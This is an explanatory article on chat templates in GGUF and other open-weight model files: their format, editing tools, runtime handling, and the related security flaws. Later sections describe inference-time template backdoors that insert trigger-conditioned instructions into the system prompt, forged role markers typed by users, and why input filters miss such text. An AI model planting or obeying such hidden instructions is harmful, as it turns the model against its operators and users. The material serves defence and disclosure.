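# Editable Chat Templates in Shared Model Files and Trust in Open-Weight Models

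## Chat templates and the files that carry them

A chat template is a short program that comes with a language model and turns a conversation into the single text the model reads. Templates matter mainly to users of open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run. When a person chats with a model on a company's website, the company stores and runs the template. A person who downloads a model receives the template with the weights, often in the same file, and a program on their own computer runs it for every message. The template is far easier to change than the weights. Anyone who republishes the file can rewrite the template with ordinary software, without training anything or having access to the computers that will run the model.

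### One text for the model

A language model receives the user's words, the operator's instructions and its own earlier replies as one sequence of tokens. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, which a component called the tokenizer converts to numbers. The model computes which token is likely to come next, the program running it appends one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. To make a chat model, developers train a base model on a huge body of general text and then train it further on conversations. The further training does not change this basic operation. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest public site for open-weight models, describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens".

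The further training adds markers that show where each message in a conversation begins, whose it is and where it ends. Programs store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The system role holds the operator's instructions, usually at the start, and developers train models to rank these above the user's. The user role holds what the user types, and the assistant role holds the model's replies. To prepare training data, developers convert each list into text with the markers added. The model learns to continue text in that format, and it works properly only if later conversations use the same format.

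The markers have no common standard. Hugging Face compares two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct's format puts a pair of instruction marks around each user message and no label on the replies, while Zephyr-7B's format puts a label with the speaker's role before every message. Hugging Face warns that these models would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. A template adds the markers automatically, so users don't need to know them.

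Suppose that an operator's system message is "Answer in one sentence." and that a user asks "Why is the sky blue?" A popular format called ChatML has one marker that opens a message and another that closes it; OPEN and CLOSE stand for them here. Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* gives a template of a few lines for this format. In plain English it amounts to the following:

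```
for each message in the conversation:
    write OPEN, the message's role and a line break
    write the message's content, CLOSE and a line break
if the calling program wants a reply:
    write OPEN, the word "assistant" and a line break
```

The loop runs twice in this case. On the first pass it writes the opening marker, the word "system", a line break, the operator's sentence and the closing marker, and on the next pass it does the same for the user's question. The condition at the end then adds the beginning of a reply. With a slash for each line break, and some spaces added for legibility, the result is one string:

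`OPEN system / Answer in one sentence. CLOSE / OPEN user / Why is the sky blue? CLOSE / OPEN assistant /`

The tokenizer turns this string into numbers, and the model continues from the final slash. Programmers call the last fragment the generation prompt. Without it, a model that needs one may continue the user's message instead of answering. Smaller errors can also lower the quality of the answers, such as an extra space or line break that did not occur in training, or a start-of-text marker added by both the template and the tokenizer.

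The model receives only the string. The original list of messages stays in the calling program, so the model cannot independently check which words came from the operator, the user or the template.

### How templates became programs

Most chat templates are written in Jinja2 (often just Jinja), a templating language that programmers first used for web pages. The opening example in Jinja's *Template Designer Documentation* is still a web page. A Jinja template is a text file, and most of its text goes to the output unchanged. Doubled braces mark a value to insert, and a brace with a percent sign marks an instruction, such as a loop or a condition. In a chat template, a loop handles any number of messages, and a condition lets the template put different marks around system and user messages.

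When Hugging Face introduced the feature, most templates were about as small as the one above. Some now run to more than 100 lines. The template of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, has about 250, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* (2026). NobodyWho, which develops a runtime (a program that loads a model file and generates text), notes that any such program has to include a Jinja interpreter and run the model's script each time a new message arrives.

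Much of the growth comes from tools. A tool is a function, such as a calculator or a web search, that the surrounding program runs when the model outputs a call to it. The program passes the template a structured description of each tool, with its name, purpose and arguments, and the template must convert it to the format used in the model's training. Command-R was trained with tools described as Python function headers, so its template converts each description into one. The template must also write out the model's earlier calls and their results.

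Templates gained further logic when some models began to write out their reasoning in a marked block before answering. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) describes how the template for Qwen-3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, handles these blocks. If the user has disabled reasoning, the template begins the reply with an empty reasoning block, so the model continues as if it had already finished reasoning. The template for QwQ, an earlier Qwen model, opened a reasoning block at the start of every reply, whether the user wanted one or not. Qwen-3's template also searches backwards for the user's latest real message, keeps the reasoning in replies after it and deletes the reasoning before it.

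According to Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template*, a template should leave image data alone and write a single placeholder where the image belongs, which other code later expands into image tokens. Since a message may be either plain text or a list of text and images, the template has to check which it is and loop over the parts if it is a list. Templates can also request the current date and time, which some system messages include.

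All of this is legitimate, but it makes an ordinary template much less neutral than the word "formatting" suggests. The Qwen-2.5 template contained a default system message, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Hugging Face says such defaults are common because they help a model answer questions about its identity. A user who wrote no system message was therefore still running the model with someone else's instructions. Hidden text in a template does not prove tampering, and neither does a condition that changes the prompt between conversations. Whether they are harmless depends on what the text contains and who put it there.

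### From the provider's release to the user's file

The model provider is the organisation that trains a model and first releases it. It usually publishes the model on a hub, a public site that hosts model files. The main hub is Hugging Face. The release is a repository, in effect a folder with a history of changes. The documentation of llama.cpp, a widely used runtime for ordinary computers, lists the files in the repository for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters. They are four large files of weights, an index to them, and separate small files for the model's configuration, tokenizer and licence.

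A folder like this is awkward to use on a laptop, mostly because of its size. Quantization shrinks it by storing the weights at lower precision. The usual methods divide the weights into small groups and replace the numbers in each group with much coarser ones, which loses some quality. According to figures on Mintlify, a site for software documentation, Llama 3.1 8B takes up 32.1 gigabytes at 32 bits per parameter and 4.9 gigabytes in one common quantized form, or roughly five bits per parameter. The quantized model is small enough for many home computers.

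For local use, the quantized weights are generally stored in GGUF, the format of llama.cpp and related programs such as Ollama. (Other runtimes, among them vLLM and SGLang, mainly serve models to many users at once from larger machines.) The GGUF specification, from the ggml software project, lists "single-file deployment" among its aims, meaning that one file should hold everything a program needs to load the model. A GGUF file therefore starts with metadata, a series of named fields for such things as the model's architecture and tokenizer, followed by the weights. One field holds the chat template as text.

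Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that providers typically release weights at full precision and leave the public to produce the quantized GGUF files that people run. A repackager is a third party who converts, quantizes or modifies a released model and publishes the result. The work takes little skill. The llama.cpp documentation links to a Hugging Face page where anyone can make a quantized copy without installing software.

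Even an honest repackager may publish a file that differs from the original in more than size. NobodyWho reports that conversions to GGUF typically omit a field, present in some providers' repositories, that identifies the marker for reasoning. Its own developers uploaded a collection of models to which they had added recommended settings for generating text, in their own format, because users kept copying those settings by hand from web pages. Adding the settings required no change to the weights, and a dishonest repackager could edit the same part of the file just as freely.

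### Templates inside and outside the model file

The template's location depends on the format. Repositories for Hugging Face's own software keep it separate from the weights, either as an entry in the tokenizer's configuration file or in its own text file, which a developer can edit directly. When a model's template is missing or wrong, Hugging Face encourages people who do not own the model to propose a template to the repository's owner for approval. Ollama's packages divide a model into layers, one of which can hold a template written in a different language, Go's template language.

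A GGUF file stores the chat template alongside gigabytes of model weights that no one can read by eye. This keeps the template from getting lost when the model is shared. Before templates came with models, users had to find the right format themselves, and mistakes produced worse answers but no error message. Hugging Face writes that mismatches had been "silently harming performance" across the field. The disadvantage is that users must accept the template and the weights together, and a changed template no longer shows up as a change to a small, readable document.

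Storing the template in a separate text file makes it easier to inspect. A reader can open the file in a browser and compare it with the provider's, whereas reading a template inside a GGUF file requires a program or web page that extracts it. Separate storage does not by itself prevent tampering, because a repackager can copy the whole repository and alter the text file as easily as a template inside a GGUF file.

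Fogel and colleagues describe a model file as a pair (θ, T), where θ is the weights and T is the template, a function that turns a conversation into the sequence of tokens the model receives. Given a conversation *m*, the model therefore responds to T(*m*) rather than to *m* itself. If a repackager replaces T with another template T′, the file becomes (θ, T′). Comparing the weights before and after would show no difference, but the model may now answer the same conversation differently because its input has changed.

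A model's reputation comes mostly from θ. Providers publish test results for it, outside researchers study it, and people choose a download by its name. Those tests also ran with some template, but the name doesn't guarantee that the downloaded file contains the same one. Fogel and colleagues think that users generally take the template for a pure formatting layer. They cite no survey, but the claim is plausible because templates play a small part in most people's idea of a model. *Trust at Inference Time*, the software company Splunk's study of templates in public GGUF files, describes the template as a "quiet, persistent policy layer", which is closer to what the longer examples do.

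In *From discovery to large scale validation*, Pillar Security, an AI security company that employs two of the researchers behind the paper by Fogel and colleagues, argues that the difficulty lies more in habit than in technology. Anyone who reads a template can find conditions that do not belong there, the company says, but people do not yet treat templates as security-relevant code. However, reading a template helps only those who know what the original contained, and a repackager's file need not include the original for comparison. This leaves it unclear what a user is trusting in a downloaded model, since part of it is a program that any republisher can rewrite.

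## How a template is stored and edited

A GGUF file stores the chat template near the beginning as a text field, like the model's name or licence. People have good reasons to edit the template, since the ones that come with models sometimes contain mistakes.

### The parts of a GGUF file

Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the GGUF specification from a widely used Linux distribution, lists the parts of a file in order. The first four bytes spell GGUF, which lets a program recognise the format. The next four hold the format's version, currently 3. Two eight-byte numbers follow, one for the number of tensors (tables of numbers, each holding the weights for one part of the model) and one for the number of metadata entries. These fields take up the first 24 bytes of every GGUF file.

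The metadata entries come next, one after another. Each consists of a key (the field's name), a code for the value's type, and the value, in that order. The specification defines 13 types, including whole numbers of several sizes, true-or-false values, text and lists. Some entries describe the model to people, with its name, author and licence. Others hold what the runtime needs, such as the number of layers and the tokenizer's whole vocabulary. The entries differ in length and the file has no index to them, so a program starts with the first entry and uses the recorded lengths to find each one after it.

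A description of each tensor follows the metadata. It gives the tensor's name, its dimensions, the format of its numbers and its offset, the distance in bytes from the start of the weights to the start of that tensor. After the last description, zeros pad the file to the next multiple of 32 bytes, or of another number if the metadata specifies one. The weights start after the padding and take up the rest of the file. The padding lets the operating system map the weights directly into memory, so a large model loads quickly.

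GGUF replaced older formats that stored settings as a list of values without names. Programs identified each setting by its position in the list, so adding a setting made new files unreadable to existing programs. GGUF names each setting, so developers can add new ones and older programs can ignore them.

The chat template benefits from this flexibility, but the format gives it no special treatment. The specification describes the field in one line, as a Jinja template "that specifies the input format expected by the model", and links to Hugging Face's documentation. Its section on prompting contains only a note that the material is still to come. The specification limits keys to 65,535 bytes and tensor names to 64 bytes, but sets no limit for text values. It also has no rules about what a template may add to a prompt.

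### The template's own entry

Text always has the same form in GGUF. Eight bytes give the length, and the text itself follows, with no mark at the end. A text entry in the metadata therefore contains two lengths, one for the key and one for the value. The chat template's entry looks like this:

| Part of the entry | Size in bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the key | 8 | 23 |
| Key | 23 | `tokenizer.chat_template` |
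| Type of value | 4 | 8, the code for text |
| Length of the value | 8 | the template's length in bytes |
| Value | varies | the template |

Everything before the template takes 8 + 23 + 4 + 8 = 43 bytes, so an entry with a 2,500-byte template is 2,543 bytes long. The length counts bytes, not characters. Plain English letters take one byte each, but a Chinese character usually takes three.

Even a long template is tiny compared with the weights. If the 250 or so lines of Gemma 4's template average 60 bytes, its entry is about 15,000 bytes. In a 4.9-gigabyte file, the size of the quantized Llama 3.1 8B, that would be roughly one byte in 326,000. Someone who checked only the size of a download would almost certainly miss any plausible edit to the template.

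A file can also contain several templates. llama.cpp's *convert : support models with multiple chat templates*, a 2024 change to its conversion software, keeps the default template under the usual key. It stores each additional template under a key formed by adding the template's name to the end of the usual one, and it records the names in a separate list. Hugging Face's documentation gives two standard names, one for tool use and one for retrieval-augmented generation, in which the surrounding program looks up documents and puts them in the prompt. A person who reads only the default entry does not see these other templates.

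### A harmless edit, step by step

Suppose a small firm runs a model whose template contains Qwen-2.5's default system message, and the staff add a sentence after it: "Use metric units in replies unless the user asks otherwise." The addition is 60 bytes long, including the space before it. Like the rest of the default message, it reaches the model only in conversations that have no system message of their own.

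If the template was 2,500 bytes long, the editing program inserts the sentence and raises the entry's recorded length to 2,560. The key and type stay the same, and so does the count of metadata entries at the start of the file, because the edit creates no new entry. Everything after the insertion moves 60 bytes further into the file.

The padding may then need adjusting. Suppose the tensor descriptions used to end 6,000,010 bytes into the file. The next multiple of 32 is 6,000,032, so the original file had 22 bytes of padding. After the edit the descriptions end at 6,000,070, the next multiple is 6,000,096, and the program writes 26 bytes of padding. The weights now start 64 bytes later than before. (In a file whose old padding was 28 bytes or more, the same sentence would move them by only 32 bytes, because the padding would absorb the rest.)

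| Part of the file | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier, version and counts | 24 bytes | 24 bytes |
| Template's entry | 2,543 bytes | 2,603 bytes |
| Other metadata and all tensor descriptions | 5,997,443 bytes | the same bytes |
| Padding | 22 bytes | 26 bytes |
| Start of the weights | 6,000,032 | 6,000,096 |
| Weights | 4.9 gigabytes | the same bytes |

Every tensor has moved, but the tensor descriptions need no correction because their offsets count from the start of the weights, not the start of the file. A tensor that began 500,000,000 bytes into the weights still begins there. The runtime finds it by working out where the weights start and adding the offset. According to the specification, counting this way makes files easier to write. The llama.cpp code on Searchfox, a source code browser, counts offsets the same way.

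None of this requires the means to train a model. To train one, developers run many examples through it and adjust the weights a little each time, usually on graphics processors (GPUs), which can do many calculations at once. The firm can edit the template without running the model. The editing program copies the weights from one file to another without interpreting them, so most of the work is copying a few gigabytes on a disk. For their experiments, Fogel and colleagues wrote a utility that replaces the template and leaves the tensor data unchanged. They estimate that a researcher who already has the original file can use the utility to produce an altered one in under a minute.

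The only real difficulty in inserting the sentence by hand is the length field, which must be corrected or the file will break. With the old length, the runtime would read 2,500 bytes, stop 60 bytes short of the template's end, and read the next eight characters as the length of the next key. Eight letters read as a number come to several quintillion, far above the limit for a key. Editing programs avoid this by recalculating the length automatically.

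The edit leaves few traces in the finished file. Under the specification, the metadata or the architecture definition should record any way the weights differ from the original model's, such as quantization, but this does not extend to the template. The file naming scheme covers the model's name, size, version and quantization but not its template, so the firm's file can keep its old name and still follow the scheme. Optional fields identify the model's source and the person who quantized it, but these are text fields like the template, so anyone who edits the file can rewrite them or leave them unchanged.

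### Ordinary editing tools

The llama.cpp project distributes several small programs for working with GGUF metadata. According to their package's page on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, one prints the metadata, another changes simple values, and a third copies a file while adding, changing or removing metadata. The project also distributes a graphical editor for people who would rather not type commands.

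The copying program suits template changes because a new template rarely has the same length as the old one. When its developers added the program, they described updating chat templates as its most important use. Debian's *gguf-new-metadata*, the program's manual page, lists three ways to supply the new template: as text in the command, from a tokenizer configuration file, or from a separate template file. A repackager can therefore download the provider's current template and put it into a GGUF file without retyping it.

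Debian's *gguf-set-metadata* (2026) describes a program for changing "a simple value", such as a number. A number takes up the same space whatever its value, so the program can overwrite it in place without copying the whole file. The program prompts for confirmation by default and has a trial mode that changes nothing.

The GGUF Editor, a web page on Hugging Face, lets people edit a template without installing anything. The user searches for a model, picks a GGUF file in its repository and sees the metadata as a table, then selects the template's key and edits the text in a box. The page lists the changes and offers the edited file as a download. The file can come from someone else's repository, but the edits change only the user's copy. Users can also run the editor on their own computers and open files there.

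Other web tools save the edited file to the hub. One on Hugging Face changes a metadata field, uploads the file again and records the field's name and new value in the repository's history. *Extend GGUF Editor*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, mentions an editor built into the site itself, which Hugging Face has presented as a way to update fields such as the chat template. A contributor to the thread advises users to keep the original file and test the edited one in their intended runtime. An entry with a misspelt key can be valid GGUF but have no effect, because runtimes look for the standard name.

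Such an edit can be quick even when the file is large. *GGUF Header Edit Benchmark* reports timings for a script that changes the beginning of a file on Hugging Face, uploads only that part and opens a request for the repository's owner to accept the change. A five-gigabyte file took about two minutes and a ten-gigabyte file a little over three, though files of 7 and 7.5 gigabytes each took nearly five. These timings come from a single script and may not hold for other connections or times, but they are consistent with the layout, since the changed part is a small share of the file.

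A template stored outside the model file is even easier to edit, because any text editor can open it. If the template has its own file, it appears with its line breaks and indentation. In a tokenizer configuration file, it is one long string with escape codes for line breaks and some quotation marks, and an error in the escaping can make the whole file unreadable.

Hugging Face's *Chat Template Editor*, another web page, lets authors edit and test a template. For an ordinary repository, a signed-in user can turn the edited template into a proposed change. For GGUF files, users can only edit and test the template there, and the page directs them to the GGUF Editor to save the result. The page also carries a warning that the template it displays may differ from the one in a particular GGUF file. A repository often has a dozen or more GGUF files at different levels of quantization, and Hugging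 Face's programming interface, which supplies the template, returns the default template from an arbitrary one of them.

### Faults and repairs

The GGUF Editor's help page includes updating a chat template among its four worked examples of common edits. It warns that templates often have bugs and are sometimes "just plain wrong", in which case the user has to replace them before the model can receive proper prompts. The PyPI page for *ggufdoctor*, a program that tests templates in GGUF files, lists typical faults. A template may be missing or broken, use markers that are not in the model's vocabulary, or produce a different prompt from the original model's. It may also give different results in Hugging Face's software and llama.cpp.

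Some templates were correct when written but are now outdated. In the example on the ggufdoctor page, a quantized file of the coding model Qwen3-Coder has a template that cannot handle messages divided into typed parts, such as text and an image. The program reports this as information rather than an error, with a note that older templates predate such messages. A user whose software sends messages in the newer form has a good reason to update the template, even though nobody damaged the file.

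A template can also fail because of a mistake in another metadata field. The help page describes a model whose metadata lists the marker that opens a message as ordinary text instead of a special token. The template writes the marker correctly, but the tokenizer splits it into six fragments, so the model never receives the single token it learned to recognise. Another common mistake is to name the wrong token as the end of a reply, which makes the runtime generate text indefinitely. A user can fix either mistake by changing one or two numbers in the metadata.

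Model providers also revise their templates after release. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, keeps a database of public models with the history of each repository. The history of the GGUF files that Unsloth, a prominent repackager, made from Google's Gemma 4 31B includes a 2026 entry, "New Gemma chat template update by Google". The entry comes after several earlier uploads, so Unsloth had to change files it had already published to keep up with Google's revision. The same line appears in the record for the smaller Gemma 4 E4B. It gives no details of what Google changed or why.

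Work on tool calls led to a similar round of updates in 2024. Some models had come with separate templates for tool use and retrieval, but earlier conversions to GGUF had kept only the default one. The developer CISCai, who wrote both the GGUF Editor and llama.cpp's copying program, asked the repackagers to add the missing templates. CISCai wrote in *Update chat template* that they would not have to quantize the models again and, for a model split over several files, would need to replace only the first. Replacing the first file is enough because the template is stored at the beginning.

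The update could still be a burden. In the discussion *Update chat templates*, which CISCai opened, one repackager replied that he had made his files on a rented server that he no longer had. To change a few thousand bytes, he would have to download every version of the model, edit each one and upload them all again. He asked whether he could publish a small file with only the metadata instead, and CISCai said this was not possible. A repackager in this position may well leave the old template, so people who download the model later would get one that the provider has since replaced.

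Even a successful update could be hard to notice. In *Update chat template*, a discussion of the same change, a user saw little change in the prompt and asked how to tell whether the edit had worked. The answer was that programs at the time used only the default template, so the new ones had no effect yet. To confirm that the new templates were in the file, the user had to look at the metadata.

A wrong prompt is not necessarily the repackager's fault. *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, another thread on Hugging Face's forum, concerns a model that had one template in its GGUF file and a different, less complete one when a user obtained it through Ollama. A contributor concluded that the repackager had probably preserved the right template and that the service connecting Hugging Face to Ollama had replaced it with a worse one. The contributor relied on the user's description,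 and the diagnosis was not confirmed. The contributor added that such mismatches occasionally occur when a new model family differs a lot from the previous one.

People also edit templates for honest reasons other than repairing a fault. An organisation may want its own default instructions in every copy of a model it gives to staff, as in the example of metric units, or it may want the model to refuse more reliably. Someone who runs the model on a single machine can often get the same result by choosing another template when starting the runtime. Editing the file itself is more convenient for a group, because the new template is copied along with the file.

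A poor template can affect safety as well as the quality of answers. *ChatBug*, a 2024 paper, examined models that receive conversations in a different format from the one used in their training. According to Fogel and colleagues' summary, the mismatch can weaken a model's alignment, so that it complies with requests it would otherwise refuse. A likely explanation is that developers teach refusals with conversations in the standard format, and this training carries over imperfectly to other formats.

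*ChatBug* examined mismatches between the format a model is trained on and the format it is used with, not altered templates. A repackager who leaves out a marker, or a programmer who makes a small mistake when writing the prompt by hand, could in principle weaken a model's refusals by accident. This is another reason to keep templates easy to correct. If repackagers had to rebuild the whole model to change a template, more faulty templates would stay in circulation, and some might make models less safe.

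It also makes a difference between two templates hard to interpret. A repackager's template may differ from the provider's because the repackager corrected an error first. An unedited template may also stop matching because the provider has published a new version that the repackager has not yet adopted, as must have happened with Unsloth's Gemma 4 files between Google's update and Unsloth's own. A malicious edit would produce a mismatch too, using the same tools and leaving the weights unchanged. A user who finds a mismatch therefore has reason to read the changed lines before suspecting whoever published the file.

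## How a runtime chooses and runs the template

An altered template can affect a model only if the runtime uses it, and runtimes differ in where they look for a template and how much they let it do. A template can cause harm by exploiting a flaw in the runtime to run commands on the host computer, or by putting unwanted instructions in the prompt. Developers can fix the flaw, but adding text to the prompt is a template's normal function.

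### One request, step by step

Suppose a small firm's help desk uses llama-server, the llama.cpp program that makes a model available to other software. By default, the server accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. The help desk application sends the server the two messages from the earlier example (the operator's "Answer in one sentence." and the user's "Why is the sky blue?") and descriptions of any tools the model can call.

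The server chose a template when it loaded the model, and it now runs that template on the messages. According to llama.cpp's notes on its Jinja engine, the engine splits the template's source into small units, arranges them into a tree of statements, and runs those statements with the messages as data. The server tokenizes the resulting string and passes it to the model. When the model responds, the server separates any reasoning and tool calls from the answer and sends everything back to the application.

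The application normally has access only to the messages it sent and the reply it received, but a developer can run the steps in between one at a time. According to llama.cpp's server documentation, a request to `/apply-template` returns the finished string without running the model, and `/tokenize` shows how the tokenizer divides a text. A third endpoint, `/completion`, generates text directly from a finished string. An application that formats its own prompts and sends them to `/completion` never runs the chat template, but its developer must then insert every marker correctly.

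### Where each runtime looks for a template

llama-server uses the template in the model file unless the operator supplies another. Debian's *llama-server*, the program's manual page from August 2026, describes two ways to do so. The operator can name one of more than 50 built-in templates or point the server to a template in a separate file.

The manual also lists the Jinja engine as on by default. llama.cpp made this the default in December 2025, according to *Restores previous llama.cpp jinja behavior* (ieaves, 2026), a change to RamaLama, a tool that runs models in containers. With the engine on, the server runs whatever template the file contains. If it is turned off, llama.cpp accepts only commonly used templates and formats messages with its own code, so instructions a repackager added to the Jinja text should have no effect.

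The new setting broke some models. One small model's template looped over the parts of a message but received plain text, so the server would not start. The error message suggested turning Jinja off or supplying another template. RamaLama's developers restored the old behaviour in February 2026. Two programs built on the same version of llama.cpp may therefore treat the same file differently.

When Fogel and colleagues tested a web-browsing agent, they used the option to supply a separate template to give llama-server the altered one. The test therefore shows how the model reacted to the template, but not that the server would have loaded it from the model file. According to the llama.cpp manual, however, the embedded template is the default, and the researchers' short public demonstration does alter the template inside the file.

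Python programs often use llama.cpp through a package called llama-cpp-python. According to *What Is the Right Way to Configure GGUF Models?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, the package first looks for a formatting function supplied by the program, then a format the program has chosen by name, then the embedded template. If it finds none of these, it uses the format of Llama 2, an older Meta model. The thread advises developers to turn on detailed messages, which show the format the package has selected.

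It is harder to determine how Ollama chooses and runs a template. Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* describes the Modelfile, a short file of instructions for building a model package, one of which sets the full prompt template. Ollama's templates use Go's template language, so a Jinja template from a GGUF file cannot run there unchanged.

According to an older Ollama document, from version 0.1.42 the program read the embedded Jinja template to identify the format a model needed, then created a suitable template automatically. In the document's example, importing a Gemma model produced the message "using autodetected template gemma-instruct". A template in the Modelfile turned this detection off. Because the embedded template served mainly to identify the format, a sentence hidden in it would probably not have reached the model.

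That does not make Ollama users safe. The current *Modelfile Reference* does not state what happens to an embedded Jinja template. Release notes for version 0.32.3, reproduced in FreeBSD's *misc/ollama*, list new chat, reasoning and tool support for one model family and a fix for another's tool calls. This suggests that Ollama handles some models with dedicated code. Fogel and colleagues report that their altered templates worked about equally well in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, which they attribute to each runtime receiving an identically formatted prompt. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Ollama replacing the embedded template with its own, unless the altered template reached Ollama by another route, such as the Modelfile.

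A repackager who publishes an Ollama package can also write the hidden instruction in Go's template language, which supports conditions too. The package stores that template separately, so reading the GGUF field would not show the instruction. The command `ollama show --modelfile` displays an installed model's Modelfile, including the template.

vLLM uses the model's own template unless the operator supplies a file. *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?*, a 2026 thread on vLLM's forum, shows that the choice can be awkward even when nobody has tampered with anything. vLLM's guide to Gemma 4 recommends a template from vLLM's own collection, which suits the code that vLLM uses to recognise reasoning and tool calls. A user found that this template left out the reasoning during tool calls, and that going back to the model's own template solved the problem. The reply warned that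 the model's own template could cause subtle faults in longer conversations with tools. An operator who followed the guide would not be running a repackager's template, but for reasons that have nothing to do with security.

SGLang also reads the template in a model file, as a security advisory discussed below shows. It is less clear which template takes priority in LM Studio, a desktop program for running models. In June 2025, Fogel and colleagues told its developers about altered templates. The developers replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download. The reply doesn't settle that question, but it gives users no reason to expect LM Studio to check templates for them.

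### Templates that run code on the host

A Python program renders a Jinja template in an environment, which determines what the template may do. In an ordinary environment, a malicious template may be able to use the objects it receives to reach Python's internal functions and run commands with the same rights as the runtime. A sandboxed environment blocks those steps but still allows the loops, conditions and text that a chat template needs.

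This freedom did little harm while programmers rendered only templates they had written themselves. But a model file contains a template written by someone else, and llama-cpp-python originally rendered it without a sandbox. GitLab's *CVE-2024-34359* describes the flaw (CVE numbers identify publicly known security flaws). The package read the template from the GGUF file's metadata while loading the model and rendered it to build each prompt. If someone downloaded a malicious file and chatted with the model, the template's writer could take control of their computer.

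The US government's vulnerability database published the flaw on 14 May 2024 (NVD, *CVE-2024-34359*, 2024). Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2024-34359 llama-cpp-python* rates it critical and lists llama-cpp-python versions as vulnerable from 0.2.30 until the fix in 0.2.72, which restricts what templates can do. Fluid Attacks also gives an EPSS score of about 59%, a statistical estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit the flaw within 30 days. An installation from early 2024 that nobody has updated remains vulnerable.

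Almost two years later, SGLang turned out to have the same weakness. CERT/CC (2026), a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, published an advisory on 20 April 2026. SGLang's reranking feature, which sorts documents by relevance to a query, also rendered a model's template without a sandbox. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security researcher Stuart Beck found and reported the flaw.

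INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10. The score reflects an attacker's ability to run any Python code on the server more than how often the conditions for an attack would occur. An operator first had to load the attacker's model file, and a request then had to reach the reranking feature, which many chat services never use. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected, so operators need 0.5.11 or later.

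The known vLLM flaws from 2025 instead involved templates sent with requests. vLLM allowed applications to send them, which is convenient for testing but lets a caller decide what program the server runs. GitLab's *CVE-2025-61620* (2025) explains that a caller could use this to exhaust the server's processor or memory. A template with excessive loops was enough, and a sandbox that only blocks access to files and commands does not prevent such loops. The attack can slow or crash the server, but it does not steal files. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-61620* rates the problem as moderate because an attacker needs access to the server or some other way to supply a template.

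vLLM's developers fixed this by changing how the server handles templates that arrive in requests. Miggo's *CVE-2025-61620*, an analysis of the fix, traces the problem to the function that receives chat requests, which had passed callers' templates on without adequate checks. Tenable's *CVE-2025-62426* covers a related flaw. Here a request could include settings for the template, and vLLM used them before checking that they were valid, so one caller could hold up everyone else's requests for a long time. Version 0.11.1 fixed it.

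A malicious model file could in principle contain the same kind of excessive loop, but an attacker would gain little, since the model would stop working and the user would delete it. The vLLM cases matter more to operators who let outsiders send requests, because they have to consider templates from callers as well as the one in the model file.

llama.cpp avoids the specific problem of Python's internal functions because its engine is written in C++. llama.cpp's notes list the only kinds of value a template can handle, among them numbers, text and lists, along with a set of built-in functions. A template therefore has no Python objects to start from. A C++ program can have serious flaws of its own, so this is no guarantee, but it does rule out the route used in the llama-cpp-python and SGLang cases.

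### Instructions that a sandbox allows

A template can cause harm without running commands on the host. It can add a sentence to the system message, and the model may follow that sentence as if the operator had written it. This takes the same Jinja features that Qwen-2.5's template uses for its default system message. An ordinary condition can make the sentence appear only when the user's message contains a certain phrase.

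A sandbox cannot block this, because it checks whether an operation could reach the host's files or commands, and adding text to a prompt does neither. It cannot distinguish a legitimate default from a malicious instruction. Fogel and colleagues point out that updates fixing every known code-execution flaw in a runtime would not stop a template backdoor either, because the backdoor uses only features that any compatible runtime has to support. Removing those features would also break ordinary templates.

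llama.cpp has a protection called input marking that might seem to help. It deals with users who type formatting markers into their messages. A user might write text that appears to close the user message and open a system message, followed by a claim to be an administrator. In the finished string, the forged system message would look the same as the operator's real one. llama.cpp's engine therefore keeps a record of which parts of the string came from the input. The server can use the record to treat markers typed by a user as ordinary characters.

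The engine's record of which text came from input survives most changes that a template makes. If the template converts a user's message to capitals, the result still counts as input. If it places the message after a marker, the engine keeps the two parts separate and labels only the message as input. This labeling can break non-malicious templates. Some build a marker by inserting the message's role between two fixed pieces of text, and because the role comes from the input, the marker does not work as intended.

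The protection does not stop a template backdoor. The engine labels text from the messages as input but leaves text from the template unlabelled, so it treats a malicious instruction in the template the same way as a genuine marker. The design is a reasonable defence against dishonest users, but it assumes that the template can be trusted.

### Why filters on user input miss the added text

Many applications check a user's message before passing it on. The check may be a list of forbidden phrases or a second model trained to recognise attempts at manipulation. Either way, it runs before the template does. Suppose the help desk's template adds "Use metric units" to every system message, as a harmless stand-in for something worse. The sentence is visible at only one of the points where an application might look:

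| Point in the request | What it contains | Is the added sentence visible? |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | The question | No |
| Application's message list | The question and the operator's instruction | No |
| Finished prompt | Both messages, the markers and the added sentence | Yes |
| Model's reply | The answer | Only through its effect |
| Tool call | The action that the model requests | Only through its effect |

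A better filter in the same place would not help, because the malicious instruction does not yet exist when the filter checks the user's message. The question about the sky is harmless, so the filter should let it through. The wording of a trigger can be just as harmless, such as a polite request for accuracy.

Defences against prompt injection face a similar problem. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. One common defence puts marks around this material and tells the model to treat the text inside them as data. A template can add its instruction to the system message, outside the marks, where the operator's instructions normally go. For this reason, Fogel and colleagues call the added text "architecturally unreachable by input-level defenses".

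The claim is correct for a filter that reads only the user's messages or retrieved documents, but the added sentence is visible to a filter that reads the finished prompt. Defences can also influence the model itself. One tested defence added a warning to the prompt, which reduced the attack's success in one model but also stopped the agent from doing its ordinary work.

With llama.cpp, an application can check the finished prompt by requesting it from `/apply-template`, inspecting it and sending the same string to `/completion`. If the application instead asked the server to build the prompt again, the model might receive text that the application had not checked, because a template's output can change between runs, for example if it inserts the time.

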